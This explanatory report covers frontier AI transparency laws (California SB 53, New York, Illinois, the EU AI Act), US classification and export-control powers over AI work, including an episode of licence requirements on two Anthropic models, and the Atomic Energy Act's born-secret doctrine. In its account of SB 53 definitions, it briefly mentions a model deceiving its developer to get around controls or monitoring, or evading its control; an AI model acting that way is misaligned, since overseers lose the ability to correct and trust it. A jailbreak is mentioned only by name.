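# Wartime secrecy law and public transparency for frontier AI

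## What must frontier AI developers disclose today, and to whom?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies, many of them American, build such models. They train a model by running an enormous amount of computation over text and other data, which gradually adjusts the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model produces, and anyone who has them can run it.

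In the past two years, three American states and the European Union have placed transparency duties on frontier AI developers, meaning legal duties to publish information or report it to an authority. The United States government also has much older secrecy laws, written for nuclear weapons, patents with military uses, and the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids. So far the two bodies of law have had little to do with each other. A war with China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, could change that quickly, since the US government might then treat frontier models as military assets. How much disclosure would survive depends first on how much there is now, which is less than the word "transparency" suggests.

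Developers disclose information to three audiences. The public gets documents on company websites, and a government office receives reports in confidence. The third audience is selected partners: outside testers, auditors, businesses that build products on the model, and organisations with early access under the federal review of new models that began in 2026. A developer can disclose the same safety test to all three in different levels of detail. The outside tester may see the questions and the model's answers, while the public reads a paragraph about the result.

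### California

The oldest of the state laws is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two tiers of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall on large developers, and only they face the law's penalties of up to $1 million per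 violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would be breaking the law but would not be subject to these penalties.

Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

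A large developer must publish a framework for handling such risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside testers, and how it guards unreleased weights against theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The developer, not the state, sets the safety threshold in the framework, and it violates the act if it departs from what it wrote.

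Frontier developers must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new model. Smaller developers need only give a contact address, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. Because summaries are enough, they can keep the underlying test data private. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks at release, can serve as the report.

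A developer must publish this report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A model that a company keeps for its own staff therefore needs no public report, however capable it is. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

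The Office of Emergency Services also receives incident reports. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the report needs to include little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or a public-safety agency instead of the Office.

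California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights in full and no harm followed, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California. The fourth category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

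### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law word for word, including both thresholds, the definition of an incident, and the contents of the framework and the transparency report.

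New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company subject to both laws will usually report to New York well before California's deadline. The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. That office can write rules, and the act expressly lets it consider further publication or reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its significant owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Repeat violations can carry a penalty of up to $3 million each.

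Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going further than the other two states' laws because it requires developers to retain an independent auditor. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The duty to report incidents has no later date, so it appears to start when the act takes effect.

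The audit clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show one way to let an outsider see secret material. Each year a large developer must pay a third party to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises, copy nothing and limit note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the company may still apply its redactions, so the officials who enforce the law may know less than the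 auditor.

California, New York and Illinois all let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal report when the report is filed. California's text allows a federal standard under which the state receives nothing. Illinois accepts only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

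There is still no comprehensive federal law, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted on 2 December 2026. The administration has tried to override state AI laws mainly through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The first version of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to preserve stricter state laws and expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For now, the state laws set the minimum requirements,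 and Davis Wright Tremaine's note on Illinois calls them a de facto national standard because the big developers operate in all three states.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so an American developer that sells there must provide documents to a foreign regulator. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the basic duties. Developers must give technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to "downstream providers", the businesses that build the model into their own products. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

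Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Models usually fall into this category if their training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under the act's Article 55, developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

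The act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, but it sets no deadline in days. A voluntary Code of Practice does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume that a company which follows the Code also complies with the act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents, including risk analysis, model behaviour and external evaluations.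 On paper, this is much more than the summaries in an American transparency report, but it goes to the AI Office rather than to the public. Confidentiality rules elsewhere in the act protect whatever regulators obtain under Article 55, as the annotated text *Article 55* shows.

The table compares the duties as of December 2026. Before publishing a document under the state laws, a company may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

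| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028) | Public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report (all three states; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Public | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident, California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No; anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
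| Critical safety incident, New York (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No; anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| Critical safety incident, Illinois (from 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No; anonymised yearly totals by 2029 |
| Incident with imminent danger to life (all three states) | An appropriate police or safety authority | 24 hours | No duty to publish |
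| Summary of risk from internal use (all three states) | The state office | Every three months, or another schedule | No |
| Independent audit, Illinois (from 2028) | Auditor sees originals; state and public get a redacted report | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | In part |
| Technical documentation, EU | AI Office on request; downstream providers | Kept up to date | No |
| Summary of training content, EU | Public | From release | Yes |
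| Model Report, EU (Code signatories) | AI Office | Before release | Not as a rule |
| Serious incident, EU | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 or 5 days under the Code for the cases above | No |

### What companies publish by choice

Much of what outsiders know about frontier models is not in that table. No state law requires a company to publish research papers, whether on how it trained a model or on a new way of detecting deception. After an incident, the short statement goes to a state office, and the company decides whether to publish a detailed account. It also decides what to include in a system card beyond the required summaries. SB 53 "encourages" but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

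The frameworks themselves began as a voluntary practice. The New York legislature found that the major developers had already made them an industry practice, but that the information was not consistent or sufficient across companies. The statutes made only some voluntary disclosures mandatory. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to require incident reporting, and that incoming Democratic majorities plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Under current law, a company can stop publishing research or post-mortems at any time.

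### What a member of the public can ask for

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, is the standard tool for obtaining documents from the federal government. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate out. A requester who is refused can sue.

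FOIA covers only federal agency records. State files fall under each state's own law (Illinois's is also called the Freedom of Information Act), and no such law covers company files. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data held by a private group working on a federal grant were not agency records, because the agency had never exercised its right to obtain them. So nobody can use FOIA to request documents directly from an AI company. FOIA can apply to the company's documents only if a federal agency obtains them, which could happen if California forwarded an incident report to the federal government, as SB 53 permits.

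Even then, four of the exemptions would limit disclosure. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under a presidential order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute shields from release. The secrecy clauses in the state AI laws would not trigger Exemption 3, because they are not acts of Congress.

Exemption 4 matters most to companies. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an outsider has given the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the test for "confidential" easier to meet. Information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive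 harm. An unpublished safety test that a developer gives an agency under a promise of confidentiality fits that description almost exactly. Exemption 5 protects the government's internal memos and drafts that precede a decision, as well as its lawyers' advice. If agency staff tested a model and disagreed about the results, Exemption 4 would probably cover the company's data and Exemption 5 the staff's discussion, and both could be withheld from the public without being classified.

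The states restrict public access more directly. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports of danger from the California Public Records Act, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have similar exemptions for incidents and internal use. Incidents are instead disclosed in a yearly report that anonymises and aggregates them. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services must send it to the legislature and the governor. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover disclosures to journalists.

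California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any such limit on public access. In the last section of SB 53, the legislature says that publishing details from these reports could endanger people or hinder the authorities' response to an incident.

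## When can the US government classify a private company's AI work?

The US government currently cannot classify most of a frontier developer's own work to stop the company from publishing it. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, and most frontier AI work is private. But a company can sign away much of this protection, and in June 2026 the government used export law, rather than classification, to restrict two private models.

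### The rules for classifying information

The rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009. The order is still in force, and Presidents Trump and Biden both kept it, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, still described the order as the source of the rules.

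Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials authorized in writing can classify information in the first place. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Classification usually lasts ten years, although the official can extend it to 25 and, in a few cases, longer.

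The information must also concern one of eight subjects, including military plans and weapons, intelligence, foreign relations, technology "relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Information about a model that is good at breaking into computers fits several of them. The order covers information that "pertains" to these subjects, and a federal appeals court has remarked that this is not a very demanding verb, so courts are unlikely to narrow the list. Judges also defer to the government on whether disclosure would cause harm. The Department of Justice's guide cites rulings accepting that any prediction of damage is partly speculative.

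The lists of subjects and harms therefore give an AI company little protection, but the requirement of a government connection gives it much more. The government must own the information, have produced it or had someone produce it, or control it. The White House's order includes this requirement in its definition of "information", so purely private knowledge falls outside the order. (Restricted Data, the nuclear category under the Atomic Energy Act, is the exception to the requirement.) The order does not define "control", so borderline cases are open to dispute.

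Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. These limits are hard to enforce. People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the agency and then appeal to a government panel, and the public can request a declassification review. But the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reports that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline.

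A president could drop the control requirement by signing a new executive order, and presidents since Harry Truman have rewritten the rules many times. But such an order mainly directs the executive branch and people who have agreed to work with it. The government would almost certainly need a statute to silence a company that has no contract or clearance.

### Five kinds of AI work

Officials cannot classify the weights of a model that a company trained with its investors' money, however dangerous the model may be, because the government neither owns nor commissioned them. Selling the government access to the model does not change this. The answer is less clear when the government keeps a full copy on its own secure servers. An official could classify where that copy runs and what it does there, and might claim to control the copy itself. The company would still have its original, which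 it made independently and without any promise of secrecy.

If the company fine-tunes the same model for the Pentagon under a classified contract, it is producing the new version for the government. An official can then classify the new weights and the records of how well they work, though the original model would remain private. The official may not need to make a new decision if the training data was already classified, because the order requires anyone who restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", to carry the old marking over to the new material. The order predates large language models, and it is unclear whether weights "restate" their training data. But models can sometimes reproduce passages from that data, so a cautious agency would probably treat the weights as classified.

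Whether the government can classify the results of a safety test depends on who ran it. If National Security Agency staff test a model, the government has produced the results and can classify them as information about a system's capabilities. The company can run a similar test itself and publish the results, unless it uses classified questions, because the results may reveal them. This already matters in practice because Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

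A vulnerability in a classified network is the clearest case for secrecy, even if a private model found it. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, according to an Associated Press report that Reuters relayed on 24 June 2026 and the law firm HSF Kramer cites. Such flaws are in the government's own systems, and the order explicitly lists vulnerabilities among the information that can be classified. A contractor's employee who believes that a discovery needs classification must protect it immediately, before any official has ruled on it, and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the flaw is in commercial software that the company also examined independently, the company can publish the flaw but not the fact that the classified network shares it.

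The government has the weakest claim over a paper that an employee has already published about privately funded research, because it neither produced the paper nor controls it. Officials can sometimes classify a collection of individually harmless facts because the combination reveals something new, but the collection has to meet the same tests, including a connection to the government. Authors who have held a security clearance, however, have signed a nondisclosure agreement that may require them to submit drafts for review before publication. Federal funding could also give an agency a claim to the work, depending on the terms of the grant.

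### How contracts and clearances extend government control

A contract between a company and an agency can change which of the company's work the government can classify, without any new law. The order treats a contractor's files as government records when the contract puts them under the agency's control, so a record-keeping clause can determine whether an internal test report stays private.

Security clearances apply to individuals. Before seeing classified information, a person needs official approval, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the material. If the head of a company's safety team gets a clearance to learn why the NSA is worried about a model, they cannot put the reason in the system card or explain it to colleagues who lack clearances. They might also avoid the subject in later papers, since it would be hard to prove which ideas came from their own work.

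Nobody may take classified material off official premises without permission, so notes and logs from a joint test at a shared facility might have to stay there, even if the company's own engineers wrote them.

Some of these ties already exist. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. More may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memo as calling for deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models from foreign adversaries.

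The public text of NSPM-11 claims no new power to classify private work, but it tells the defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These may include joint tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, joint security research, help with vetting staff, and protection of data centres. Each activity is voluntary but could produce information that the government may classify. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing sites and a place to test AI for national security uses. Training a model at such a site would not automatically make its weights government property, but the terms of access could give an agency control over them.

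NSPM-11 is stricter about models that the military or intelligence agencies already use. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses "or other means", that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without government knowledge and approval. An agency that can veto changes to a deployed model has a better argument that it controls that version, but a much weaker claim to the commercial model it came from. Unless they grant a waiver of up to a year, agencies must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This gives companies that depend on government revenue a reason to accept broad terms.

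The memorandum orders a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad, whoever owns them. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". These controls have traditionally covered items such as chips and technical data, but in June 2026 the department applied them to two models from Anthropic, a leading American developer.

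Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released two successors, Fable 5 for ordinary customers and Mythos 5 for selected ones. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

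Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Violations carried civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to separate users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

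The reason for the order is still disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a reported "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which the company considered too narrow to justify a recall. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says that a security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised that concern with it.

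Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending an episode that had lasted 18 days.

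### Was the directive legal?

Commerce cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

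A more basic problem with treating use of a model as an export is that the weights normally stay on the company's servers, while customers send text over the internet and get text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown argues that such a bill would make little sense if the department already had that power.

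One way around the problem of remote access is to treat the model's answers as the export, since a user plainly receives them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that an answer could count as "technology" if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. The theory does not fit this order well, though it might support a narrower one about particular outputs.

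The government's side has a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, as Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and on this view it is prudent to stop a possible leak before settling the technical dispute. That might justify an emergency pause, but it leaves open whether Congress gave Commerce the power to order one.

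Critics also objected to the procedure. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days before the directive, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive was the kind of preclearance the order had ruled out, and that it had no published criteria. R Street also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such restriction.

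Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls within days of the suit becoming public, leaving much less for a court to overturn. The episode therefore shows more about what the government can do quickly than about what the law permits.

### Limits on access and limits on speech

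The directive restricted who could use the models. The reported text of the letter did not bar Anthropic from discussing them, and the company published its objections the same day. A licence requirement of this kind would not prevent a developer from publishing a safety framework or a system card, or from reporting an incident to California. Classification, by contrast, can allow people with clearances full use of a model but forbid them to describe what it does.

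An order forbidding Anthropic to publish its own findings would also be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, a problem the June directive largely avoided.

Export law can still restrict some communication, because the regulations cover non-public technical data as well as products. They generally don't cover published information, so publishing a system card would carry less legal risk than sending a confidential technical file abroad. Developers send confidential reports to the EU's AI Office, and if Commerce decided that one of these contained controlled technology, the developer might need an American licence to send it.

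Limiting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company publishes. Under the June directive, a foreign tester could read Anthropic's account of Fable 5 but could not run the model to verify that account. After Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, American customers could not run it either.

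## Could an AI model be "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act?

A model's answer about nuclear weapons could already be secret by law, even if the company that trained the model has never worked with the government. The Atomic Energy Act makes some information "born secret", or secret from the moment anyone creates it, without any official decision. But the Act covers only nuclear matters, so it gives the government no authority over how a company trains its models or over a model's skill at hacking or biology. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those, and the nuclear rule would be awkward to copy.

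### What counts as Restricted Data

The first Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946 and moved the Army's bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes an early draft that would have left basic nuclear science free and controlled only the related technical information. The drafters struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada pushed Congress towards stricter control. The final law created a broad category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it.

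The 1954 Act replaced the first one and is still in force. It opened nuclear power to private industry but barely touched the definition. Restricted Data now means "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Information leaves the category when officials declassify it or move it to another one.

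Unlike the ordinary classification rules, the Act requires no government connection. A physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home has created Restricted Data. The Act doesn't forbid her to create it, but she may not pass it to anyone without authorisation. Quist notes that the law might not let her keep her own work if she lacks a clearance.

In practice, officials have to notice private work before they can control it. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, issued rules in 1998 that allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary, acting personally and in writing, to determine that privately generated information was Restricted Data. The first such determination, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

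Declassification became easier in 1954. The 1946 Act allowed publication only if it would not "adversely" affect defence and security. Publication is now allowed if it does not pose an "undue risk", and officials must continuously review what they can release. The Energy and Defense Departments can also jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret.

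Congress made it harder to return information to the Restricted Data category. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked for an amendment that would let his department do so for some design information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*.

### Crimes and court orders

The penalty for communicating Restricted Data depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that others will use the data in one of those ways faces up to ten years. The separate crime of acquiring Restricted Data requires actual intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so a student who asks a chatbot a question out of curiosity and gets an answer that contains Restricted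 Data has probably not committed it.

Insiders, including federal contractors and their employees, also break the law if they knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if they mean no harm. The penalty is only a fine. An AI company that tests its models for the Energy Department under contract could fall into this group.

Prosecutors seldom use these provisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a trial can force the government to reveal more secrets than the defendant did, so agencies often deal with leaks internally. Even when a leak includes nuclear data, prosecutors often charge the leaker with espionage instead. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent, had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors did not charge him under the Atomic Energy Act.

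For a publisher or an AI developer, the civil power matters more. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation of the Act before it happens.

### *United States v. Progressive*

According to Quist, the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against an uncooperative private party only once. The case arose in early 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no access to classified documents. He had read published material, toured weapons plants with the government's permission, and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons without protecting much.

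The editors sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued in March.

The government's lawyers argued that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson, *AI “Born Secret”?*). On this theory, a writer can create a secret by correctly combining public facts, so the lawyers did not need to show that Morland had seen a secret document.

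Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it could help another country build one sooner. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on the grounds that those papers were historical and that no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised injunctions.

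He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights left to protect. He found that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and he blocked it.

The proceedings were partly secret. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances, but the editors refused them and so could not read parts of the case against their own article. During the spring, a researcher working for the defence found reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

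Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, put material similar to the article's in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, which led the government to drop its case against *The Progressive* the next day. The appeals court had heard arguments but never ruled, and the magazine ran the article in November.

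The only court decision on born-secret information and free speech is a preliminary order from one trial judge, which no other court has to follow. The government can cite it as a case in which a judge accepted the doctrine. An AI company can point out that the order delayed publication of the article by about six months but did not prevent it.

Other private parties complied with government requests without a lawsuit. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine cut them and destroyed the printing plates for the deleted passages, along with 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges when the Commission asked. They were working under government permits, so refusing would have been risky.

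### Could a model or its answers be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply to AI. Like Morland, a language model can combine public facts into something that nobody has published in that form. An answer that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may well communicate Restricted Data, they argue, even if all the training text was public. The Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine what its model produces.

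They distinguish between closed and open-weight models. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can filter its answers before users see them. In that case, they suggest, only the forbidden answers might be Restricted Data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the nuclear information, might be born secret from the moment training put that information there.

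This is a sensible way to think about the danger, but it's hard to find in the statute. The Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of how easily the data can get out. If an open model's weights count as Restricted Data, the weights of a closed model with the same knowledge should count too, and every engineer who handles them might need a clearance. On the other hand, weights affect everything a model does, from poetry to tax advice, and engineers cannot reliably remove one subject from them. No court has had to decide the question, but one could reasonably find that particular answers "concern" atomic weapons and the weights themselves do not.

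A developer without cleared staff cannot tell whether a convincing answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, wrong or taken from declassified material. The Energy Department can tell, but if it warns the company that a particular answer is Restricted Data, it reveals that the answer matters. This is the main reason that testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge takes place inside the government.

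A developer that tests its model and filters out dangerous answers so that they reach no one does not intend to injure the United States. The "reason to believe" offence is a bigger threat to that developer. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Judge Warren treated the publisher's reason to believe as more or less established once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have helped to make the case against themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A prosecutor could use such a warning as evidence that the company knew what its model might do.

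That would be an unfortunate result for public safety reporting, since the company that published the most candid system card would have given prosecutors the most evidence. The argument is also strained. Warren was deciding whether to stop one article whose contents the publisher had read. In a criminal case, the government must prove the required mental state beyond reasonable doubt, and a general warning about future models does not by itself show a belief that a particular answer will help an enemy. A company would be at much greater legal risk if it released its weights after the Energy Department had told it that they revealed weapon designs.

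Constitutional protection for speech probably varies with what the government wants to stop. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not the weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software. The appeals court protected source code, which programmers read, but did not extend that protection to the machine instructions that computers run. The ruling is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

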